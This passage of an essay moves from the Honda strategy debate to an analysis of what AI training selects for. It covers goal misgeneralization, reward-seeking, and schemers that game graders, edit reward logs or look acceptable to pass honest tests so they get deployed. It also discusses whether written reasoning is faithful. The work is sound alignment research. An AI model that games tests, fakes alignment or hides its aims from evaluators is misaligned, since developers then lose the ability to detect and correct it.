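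Rumelt's verdict seems right. The two accounts don't conflict much, since the consultants explained why Honda could sell cheaply and Pascale explained how it found out what to sell.

### What both accounts left out

Mair criticizes both sides for choosing the facts that suited their theories. Pascale's account includes little about Japan, where most of the planning took place. In 1952 Fujisawa started selling a small engine for bicycles through bicycle shops, bypassing the established motorcycle dealers. In 1956 he asked Soichiro Honda to design a small motorcycle for the mass market, while competitors concentrated on larger ones. The result, the Super Cub, went on sale in Japan in 1958. Fujisawa then built a factory at Suzuka, which opened in 1960 and could make 360,000 motorcycles a year, partly to bring costs down enough to compete abroad. Honda's American sales in 1960 would have used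 less than 0.4% of the factory's capacity, so Honda's cost advantage can't have come from its accidental discovery in America.

Fujisawa also chose America against the advice of his managers, who wanted to start in regions such as Southeast Asia, where more people were likely to need motorcycles. He insisted on spending Honda's small allowance of foreign currency in the United States because he thought success there would lead to success elsewhere. Accident therefore played a smaller part than it seems to in Pascale's account. Kawashima's team discovered by accident that Americans would buy the same small machine as the Japanese, through similarly unconventional shops.

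According to a popular history that Mair cites, Fujisawa expected from the beginning that the Super Cub would do well in America. If he did, Pascale's version is wrong on its central point. But the book came out more than twenty years after the event, so its claim should be treated as cautiously as Kawashima's.

Pascale's story also stops before the small-motorcycle boom collapsed in 1966. Honda's American sales later recovered with larger motorcycles, the kind the company had first expected to sell. The original plan, though wrong in 1959, would have been fairly good ten years later.

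Mair lists seven theories of strategy whose supporters all used Honda as an example, though several of the theories contradict each other. None of these supporters discussed Honda's crises of 1954, 1966, 1969 and the early 1990s. A consultant or teacher promoting a theory does better with a famous success than with a mixed record, and readers then see the success as proof that the theory's method works.

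Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, thinks there is no true story and no point in debating one. The important point for Kay is that Honda had a distinctive ability, developed products that used it and found the right way to sell them, whether by planning or by luck. That may be all a manager needs to learn from the case. But a competitor who wants to predict what Honda will do when the market changes also needs to know whether Honda worked out why the Super Cub sold, because a company that did should notice when those reasons no longer hold.

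### What the executives remembered

Mintzberg had complained that the consultants "apparently never bothered to ask" Honda. Pascale's interviews are better evidence than guesses, but he did them about twenty years after the events, and memories change. Kawashima told him that the department store Sears had offered to sell the Super Cub. Kawashima's assistant, Takayuki Kobayashi, remembered an offer from Montgomery Ward and none from Sears. In 1998 Kawashima mentioned both. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that there were probably two offers. They couldn't establish from the interviews whether Honda recalled its larger motorcycles before or after the offers, and the order affects how desperate the team would have been when it refused them.

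Executives usually have a reason to claim more foresight than they had, so an admission that they had no plan deserves some weight. But Kawashima said that the venture suited the culture of "success against all odds" that Soichiro Honda had encouraged, and in such a company a story of near disaster can be as flattering as one of brilliant planning. The interviews were also with the people in Los Angeles, who could describe their own improvising in detail but had less reason to discuss what Fujisawa was planning in Japan.

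### Learning by trial inside one company

The travelers in Alchian's example either survived or ran out of gasoline, and none of them learned anything. But a single company can learn by trying several things, keeping what works and dropping the rest. This is a third way to arrive at successful behavior, besides foresight and selection among companies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stocks four models equally and reorders each in proportion to its sales. If one model sells twice as fast as each of the others, its share of the stock after *n* rounds is

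2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 3).

That is 40% after one round, 73% after three and 91% after five. The arithmetic is the same as for Lewontin's competing strands of RNA, but no company has to fail and nobody has to forecast. The managers decide what counts as success, however, and the method can't find a product the company has never stocked.

Honda's team did learn by trial, but the rule of reordering whatever sold would have misled them in early 1960. The larger motorcycles made up most of their sales until they broke down, so the team would have ordered more of them. Instead, they had to decide that the problem was the machines rather than Americans' dislike of Hondas, and then look for customers whom motorcycle dealers didn't serve. Recognizing a useful accident took some judgment about why things had happened.

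Honda's refusal of Montgomery Ward's offer is harder to explain by trial and error. The store proposed to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half the number of motorcycles Honda sold in America in all of 1960. Kawashima turned it down without consulting Fujisawa. Kobayashi explained the refusal with a prediction that a large distributor would not act in the manufacturer's interests.

Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron think Kawashima was following precedent. Fujisawa had once given up a profitable customer for Honda's engines because Honda had to adapt its production to that customer's plans. Kawashima had worked under him since 1951, and said that before any decision he asked himself what Fujisawa would do. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that such choices are neither deliberate nor emergent, because Kawashima acted on intentions that Fujisawa might have had but never formed.

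This fits the refusal well but is a weaker fit for their other main example, Kawashima's demand that dealers pay before receiving their motorcycles. Fujisawa had made the same demand for earlier models in Japan but dropped it for the Super Cub, so Kawashima had precedents for either choice. Asking what a mentor would decide in a new country also takes more thought than copying what he did at home. Kawashima may have learned from precedent which dangers to look for, then judged for himself whether they were present.

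The slump of 1966 is a better test of whether Honda could plan. Honda sold an average of 20,000 motorcycles a month in America in 1965, but it expected to sell only 8,000 in September 1966 and 2,000 in November. Within six years of discovering the Super Cub's appeal by luck, the company had come to rely on it out of habit. It had not updated the design, which Fujisawa put down to complacency.

Managers in America wanted to cut prices sharply to clear the unsold stock. Some observers blamed the economy and the Vietnam War, but Fujisawa decided that the problem was outdated models. He arranged more bank credit, slowed production and pressed the engineers for new designs. In 1969 Honda brought out the CB750, a powerful machine for experienced riders, and Honda's American sales reached 441,200 the following year. Honda could have cut shipments just by reacting to falling sales. But Fujisawa ordered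 new designs because of what he thought had caused the fall, before the new machines had earned anything. That is good evidence of planning, although the accounts of his reasoning come from later books and interviews. In its 1968 annual report, Honda said that shipments of larger models to America were rising especially fast, which supports part of the story.

### Records from before the outcome

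At least one relevant document was written before the outcome was known, so hindsight could not have shaped it. *The Honda Motor Company And Export Sales To The United States* (2015), a blog article, describes a June 1958 survey by the Japan Machinery Federation, which predicted that more Americans would buy small, efficient motorcycles in the coming years. Kawashima read the report before his first trip and later called it "the beginning of it all". He had therefore seen a forecast of demand for small motorcycles a year before he opened Honda's American office. This doesn't show that Honda acted on the forecast, and the team's early efforts to sell larger machines suggest that it didn't.

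Honda's own sales forecasts for each model in early 1959 would be more useful. If the company meant to enter America with the Super Cub, it should have expected that model to sell best and sent more of it. Super Cubs made up only a quarter of the stock, which counts against that plan. A company might split its stock equally because it didn't know what would sell and wanted to find out, or because it hadn't thought about the question. Written instructions to compare the four models would be evidence of a planned experiment.

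The planning papers for the Suzuka factory could show how much of its output Fujisawa meant to export, where to, and at what cost. If the plans included American sales of small motorcycles, the consultants were closer to the truth than their evidence showed. If the plans covered only Japan, Honda's low costs in America were largely a by-product of its plans for the home market.

The team's letters and orders from 1960 would settle most of the remaining dispute. They would show whether Kawashima asked for more Super Cubs before the larger machines broke down, after a few shops had sold some, or only when he had nothing else to sell.

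## What AI training selects for

AI developers can't tell from their training records what a model is trying to do, because models with very different aims can earn exactly the same reward. This is true even though developers write the rules for grading a model and can save every attempt it makes. Historians of Honda had far poorer records, and had to infer what its managers intended from a few documents and old memories.

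### A trained proxy in a video game

The plainest example is a small game-playing agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned anything. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the agent had to learn to play well rather than memorize a route.

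The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right had always led to the coin, so the reward could not favor getting the coin over running right. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in situations unlike its training but pursues something other than what earned it reward.

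An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59% of test levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, a small difference that may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, an agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level after the coin was placed anywhere in the last fifth during training.

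Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how training can produce a drive to collect resources. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The test suggests that the agent had developed a drive to collect keys, though someone who saw only the training games could have taken its key collecting for a sensible plan to get the means to open chests.

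### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a general way to predict which aims training will favor. They start from the patterns of computation inside a model that affect its actions, such as one that makes a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. A pattern's influence is how much the model's behavior would change without it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, and so strengthens the patterns that produced them. Training therefore favors a pattern to the extent that it causes its own selection.

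Their main example is a model that writes code. In each training episode, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that judges the work. A simplified version of their graph of causes and effects looks like this:

the model's actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects on the world

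To find out how strongly training favors a motivation, we first ask what a model with that motivation would do in a training episode. We then trace the effects of those actions to see how much they would increase the motivation's influence in deployment, when the model does real work.

Suppose a task has ten tests, but two are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. The reward model gives a plain, honest description of the work three out of five points.

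| What the model is after | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, honestly described | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Passing every test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Passing every test and impressing the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| As many paperclips as possible in the long run | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A model whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any during a coding exercise. But if it understands its situation, it can predict that high reward will give it more influence in deployment, where it may be able to make paperclips. It therefore writes the same code as the model whose goal is reward.

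Correct code, which the developers probably wanted, gets the least reward. They could fix the faulty tests or the reward model. They could also instruct the model during training to pass every test, including faulty ones. A model that follows instructions would then pass all ten too, so training would no longer make it less obedient. Researchers call changing the instructions in this way inoculation prompting.

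Training strengthens some motivations only when the model lacks certain opportunities. For example, a model might want a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motivation. But if it can edit the file, it will do that instead, and the edit won't affect the reward that the training algorithm uses.

In this model, a motivation's influence depends on both the reward it earns and how readily training produces it in the first place, which Mallen and Shlegeris compare to the prior in Bayesian reasoning. If one motivation starts with fifty times as much influence as another, and training multiplies its influence by a tenth as much, it still ends up with five times as much. Current language models start reinforcement learning with habits from human text, and many finish it without trying some of the tricks that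 would have earned more reward. The motivation to write correct code may therefore survive even though it comes last in the table.

### Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers

The last three rows of the table are examples of the three kinds of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris think fit training equally well. A kludge is a collection of motivations, each active only in some contexts, that together earn high reward, here by passing tests and impressing the reward model. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, selection or deployment for its own sake. A schemer seeks selection as a means to a long-term goal, such as making paperclips. In the graph, a kludge's aims come before reward, a fitness-seeker's aim is reward or the influence that reward leads to, and a schemer's goal comes after both.

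A kludge is roughly like an adaptation-executor, a fitness-seeker is like a fitness-maximizer, and a schemer is like a planner with a different goal that fitness happens to serve. The first pairing works as long as we remember that adaptation-executors can plan. A model with a drive to pass tests may reason for hours about how to pass them, just as a hunter plans a hunt.

The second pairing is looser because selection depends on developers' release decisions as well as on reward. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in a controlled experiment. A model that seeks reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a model that seeks influence in deployment should refuse. Strictly, only the influence-seeking model is a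 fitness-maximizer. The reward-seeking model plans toward a very good proxy for fitness, much like a person who wanted sex above everything else.

A model that seeks reward may have no more reward to get once training ends. Mallen and Shlegeris think it might then act as though it could still be in training, which would be a clear case of lag.

Fitness-seekers can differ in smaller ways too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that basic training methods strengthen each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

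*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action earns 1 point now but loses 2 points ten steps later. Its return is 1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.30, so a model that seeks the return on its current action will take it, but a model that seeks the most reward over the whole episode won't, because the action lowers that total by 1 point. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two models behave identically, so training can't favor either.

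A schemer is somewhat like an employee who works hard for a promotion in order to change the company's direction. Biology has no good counterpart, because no animal breeds as part of a plan to do something else afterward. The employee would leave if another job offered a better route to the same goal, and a schemer might likewise give up being selected if it could copy itself to another computer instead. A schemer could also mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal its plan. Schemers may therefore fit training slightly less well than fitness-seekers do.

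Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to describe and predict behavior. They admit that the term can describe any behavior, since we can always invent a separate motivation for each action in each context. Calling a model a kludge is therefore informative only if we say which motivations it has and what they would lead it to do in a new context.

### Which kind training is likely to produce

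If all three kinds earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one training produces. Varied training tasks favor general aims, because a habit that suits one kind of task gains influence only when that task comes up, while a general aim can gain influence on every task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model practices once on each of *n* kinds of task in every round, and that each success multiplies the influence of whatever pattern produced it by 1.1. A general aim that starts with a thousandth of the influence of the specialized habits has, after ten rounds, changed its influence relative to any one of them to

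1.1^(10*n* − 10) / 1000.

The ratio stays at 0.001 with one kind of task, and rises to about 0.05 with five and 5.3 with ten. These figures depend on the assumptions that success at one kind of task strengthens the general aim equally in all the others, and that there is always more reward to gain. If the habits come to earn full reward early, training does little to strengthen anything else.

Training may also be less varied than it seems. Thousands of different tasks might share a handful of grading methods, and a kludge of motivations, one for each method, could then do as well as anything more general.

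Selection for simplicity favors fitness-seekers and schemers, because a network may need fewer parameters to represent one general aim than many specific ones. Selection for speed favors kludges, because a model can follow a habit without working out what the grader will reward. It also favors fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason from their long-term goal to the need to be selected before they can reason about the task. This advantage may be small, though, because either kind could rely on a cached plan and reason again only when something unusual happened.

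One argument for expecting schemers is that more goals would lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to seek selection, but few goals are close enough to selection to count as fitness-seeking. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because far more of the ways to fit a set of training examples fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed.

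A schemer seeks selection only while that serves a further goal, so it has to keep track of whether it still does. If seeking selection always serves the goal during training, this reasoning never changes the schemer's behavior, and Redwood Research suggests that it might disappear through disuse, leaving a fitness-seeker. This would resemble Merton's officials, who came to value the rules for their own sake. Reward alone wouldn't remove the reasoning, however, because it doesn't penalize a calculation that never affects behavior. The argument therefore depends on training also having some tendency to simplify.

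No one has measured how much each of these considerations matters, so they can't be added up. The order of events may matter more than any of them. A model that is penalized for a crude trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Other readers thought the biggest omission was that a capable model might reflect on its own aims and revise them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misbehavior of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

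### Does reward become the goal?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not usually produce agents that mainly want reward. His argument became known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target."

On one view, reward shapes an agent's aims without becoming one of them. Suppose a robot earns reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. During its successful attempts, its computations are mostly about trash and bins, so training strengthens those. Training could strengthen computations about reward only if the robot already had some and they contributed to its success. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward. But if it cares about clearing away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash.

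Turner also rejected the inference that selecting for reward produces something that wants reward. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, reports that the writer Gwern objected that Turner's argument covers too few systems, since a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Some algorithms, for example, search through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward, so reward is their goal by design. But Turner had limited the claim to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without such a search.

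A more important difficulty is that language models have already been trained on text about reward, graders and training when their reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot in the example starts with no information about reward. If a model's reasoning happens to include what the grader will check, and the model scores higher as a result, training will strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the expected result. This also weakens the comparison with evolution, because our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness for selection to strengthen.

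*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) now provides some direct evidence as well. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed graders rewarded, the copies were following the grader rather than the other authority. Across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training, this difference between the copies' code tended to grow. Differences between the other authorities stayed comparatively small.

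This counts against the idea that reward only shapes a model without the model ever thinking about it. But it doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, because a schemer would follow the grader too. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. They also note that models can cheat on tests out of a narrow habit, such as always adding a command to skip the difficult ones, without thinking about the grader. Turner's argument fits such habits well, and a kludge may consist largely of them.

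### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes the comparison with evolution further than any other work discussed here. Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to the whole population of AI systems, where retention requires only that developers reuse designs and data, or that new systems imitate old ones. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to spread systems that deceive people and gain power. For example, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it may do better for its owner.

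An AI system can spread without wanting to. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it propagates a system's information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He contrasts "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence, and the two can lead to different behavior. A planner might hoard power for its own project, while selection might favor a system that gives up some power to create others like itself.

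The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. In AI development, engineers make large changes on purpose, and companies borrow from one another so freely that lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people with foresight do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then relies on blind selection to predict that the result will be selfish.

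This criticism is convincing. Lewontin's conditions hold for both lapdogs and fighting dogs, which differ because their breeders wanted different things. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply and answered that developers don't choose freely, because whatever they select has to keep them competitive. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines competed fiercely and flying became much safer, as passengers and regulators demanded. But buyers can't see a model's motivations the way everyone can see that a plane has crashed, and its developers may not see them either. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems are opaque and compare their developers to breeders before genetics, who selected without knowing how inheritance worked, but some of those breeders' potatoes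 turned out poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system might understand how people are selecting it and hide its aims. They find this close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to want to deceive its selectors. The paperclip example avoids the circularity. Its model needs only a long-term goal, which need not be about the model itself, and a single training run could strengthen that goal without selfishness building up over generations. They would say that this isn't Darwinian evolution, and they explicitly set such cases aside, so their argument gives no reassurance about schemers.

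Within a training run the comparison with evolution is weaker still, because a pattern in a neural network leaves no offspring. Training strengthens or weakens it in place, and it shares some parameters and the same reward with other patterns. Training may also strengthen a useless pattern that happens to be active during a successful attempt, until enough other attempts separate it from the useful ones. Something closer to a lineage could arise after release if all the copies of a model read and wrote to a shared memory. Notes that led the copies to preserve and repeat them would then spread whether or not they were useful.

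Developers also have powers that neither nature nor markets have. They write the selection criterion and can change it quickly. They can put the same model through thousands of invented situations, inspect its internals, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. They can therefore select against motivations that training rewards, if they can detect those motivations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 candidate models, 60 have the intended motivations, 25 seek reward and 15 are schemers. Honest tests and other checks reject none of the models with the intended motivations. They catch 80% of the reward-seekers but only 20% of the schemers, who try to look acceptable because they want to be deployed. That leaves 60 models with the intended motivations, 5 reward-seekers and 12 schemers. The share of models with unwanted motivations falls from 40% to 22%, but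 the schemers' share of that group rises from 38% to 71%. If the developers train against the failed tests instead of discarding the models that failed, they may also teach some of the reward-seekers to recognize a test.

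## Reasoning layered on trained habits in language models

The leading language models can write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether a model is planning, because a network can also plan without writing anything down, and it can produce text out of habit that reads like a plan.

A language model agent works in a loop. The trained network takes in all the text so far, starting with its instructions, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Some words form commands, such as one to open a file, which the program carries out before adding the results to the text. The model's test-time reasoning is the step-by-step text it produces before it answers or acts. This text influences later words just as the instructions do. If the model has written that a file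 is locked and that there may be a copy elsewhere, it becomes more likely to search for the copy.

A language model can plan inside the network, in the calculations behind a single word, or in the text it writes, where it lists options and compares their likely results. It may also produce a command without planning, simply because that command usually came next in similar situations in its training.

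### Plans inside the network

Hidden planning is easiest to find in games, because researchers know what a good plan looks like. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. The paper used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version could not.

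The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land made the network much less likely to find the right first move. The average effect was large enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the altered square and the square of the first move. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal numbers, and it predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy where the network found a single best line. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the copying experiment is the stronger evidence. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*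 (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

Training can also produce planning in an agent that wasn't built to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned by the model-free method, with no built-in way to predict what its moves would do. Using probes, the researchers found whole routes for the boxes inside its network. In one level the agent began with an obvious route, dropped it as impossible and formed a longer one. By changing the plan inside the network, the researchers could steer the agent into following the new one. "Model-free"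 therefore describes how training adjusts an agent, and the trained agent may still plan. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the same point against the view that such training can produce only a bundle of competing habits.

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, although they had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems,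 and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the plans.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. In their simplest test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is planning to write "accountant", it should write "an" first. Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. When writing couplets, the larger models often chose a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of adapting the rest of the line to it.

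Other results also suggest that planning depends on size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no rhyme plan there in small open models, which seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it. All of these models are much weaker than the best current models, so the results don't set an upper limit on how far ahead a current model can plan silently.

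### When the familiar answer wins

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick, since three days after Friday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones, mostly because they answered as if there were still a trick. People got 51% of the real riddles and 81% of the altered ones right.

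Memorization explains at least part of this. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better the models had memorized a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. The off-distribution test predicts this for a habit, which follows its cue even when the response no longer fits. But Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without test-time reasoning, and even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally.

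Written reasoning can follow habits too. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered mathematics problems and famous puzzles. In the puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci sequence, a pair of rabbits breeds every month. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so there are always two. A reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial to be intended, treated the rabbits as *temporarily* infertile and produced the usual sequence. On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B identified the new condition somewhat more often than the ordinary model it was compared with. But when the models did identify it, QwQ-32B answered correctly only 49% of the time, against 59% for the ordinary model. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that reasoning reduced accuracy, but it evidently didn't solve the problem in models of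 that generation.

Newer models are far more dependable, though they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeats and variants. These questions are harder for models than most easy questions, because each family began with one that some recent model had got wrong.

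Random slips, rather than habit, can make a model inconsistent. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its tries would get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Most of the remaining errors, 73%, were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. The riddle results are therefore probably a poor guide to how the best models handle text when they have time to reason. But *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found that three frontier models sometimes gave answers that nobody could have derived from the altered text. The models may have remembered the published solutions or guessed from better-known languages.

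A habit can also override the result of successful planning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reexamines Leela's network and reports 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right move partway through its calculations but output a different one. The right move usually began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. Its look-ahead was working normally. When the researchers weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

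Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies the network's training targets, and it chose the right move in 99% of the puzzles, so the training procedure did not directly cause the mistakes. Such positions had probably never come up in training. Caution works well in ordinary games, and the network also applied it in positions where its own look-ahead had already found a better move.

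### Does written reasoning cause the act?

Written reasoning could influence what a model does without giving the real reason for it, so we need to test its influence and its accuracy separately. Lindsey and colleagues give a simple example of an inaccurate account. When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the network, one set of calculations had produced an estimate near 92, another had given the final digit, 5, and the model had combined them. The researchers point out that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, which is a separate process from learning to do it.

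That explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Reasoning written before an answer might cause it, but can also be a justification for an answer the model was going to give anyway. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the network, so doctors who use models for diagnosis may not be able to rely on that reasoning.

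One way to test whether reasoning influences a model's answer is to remove it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cuts models' reasoning short on school mathematics problems in several languages. Models sometimes gave the right answer with no written reasoning, so they didn't need it for those problems. They might have worked the answer out silently or remembered it. The paper tries to tell which by changing the question. If we change a number, a model that remembers the problem will tend to give the old answer, while one that works it out should give a new one.

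Jang and colleagues gave models altered versions of familiar puzzles and measured how much of their reasoning resembled the solution to the original. Accuracy fell little until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. This is consistent with the written reasoning influencing the answer, but a strong internal tendency toward the familiar solution could also have produced both the paragraphs and the mistake.

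On long tasks, a model's written reasoning almost certainly affects what it does. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word, and an agent that spends hours repairing a program has to rely on what it wrote earlier about which repairs failed. We could confirm that the agent's plan affects its actions by changing one line of the plan and checking whether the actions change. Even if they do, the plan may leave out why the agent is pursuing the goal at all, because the task doesn't require the agent to write that down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the accuracy of written reasoning an important uncertainty in interpreting experiments where models appear to scheme.

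### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them better at using what they learned in pretraining. If it only improves existing abilities, a model's ways of planning come mostly from human text. If it adds new ones, some of the model's methods may have no human precedent, and the graders will have influenced those methods more.

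The case for sharpening rests on what models can do when they have many tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model solves a problem on 1% of its tries. In 256 tries it will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92%.

If a model can already find a solution and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, it will look as though the model has learned something new. According to Jang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained in this way were more accurate but covered a narrower range than models without the training. We would expect this if training strengthens approaches that often work and weakens rare ones. Such training could also make a model more rigid, because it would have fewer alternatives when a familiar problem changes.

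The argument for sharpening is weaker for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion tries, which is too rare for anyone to see in practice. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time.

Reinforcement learning may also reward planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model always continues from the actual text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so a bad beginning can spoil the result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan, although they didn't test it. The Sokoban agent shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning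 without any human text, but it needed 250 million steps of practice at one small game. Language models start with a great deal of human planning in their training text, so sharpening probably accounts for much of their gain on short problems. On long tasks, it makes little practical difference whether we call the gain sharpening or new learning.

### A trained pull toward finishing

*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that training might first give an AI system something like instincts and later add a planner, with some way of settling which prevails. Such a system could have weakness of will, as people do. Leela's network is a little like this when its caution overrides its look-ahead. But a system can also use planning to satisfy a trained drive, as people plan how to satisfy their appetites.

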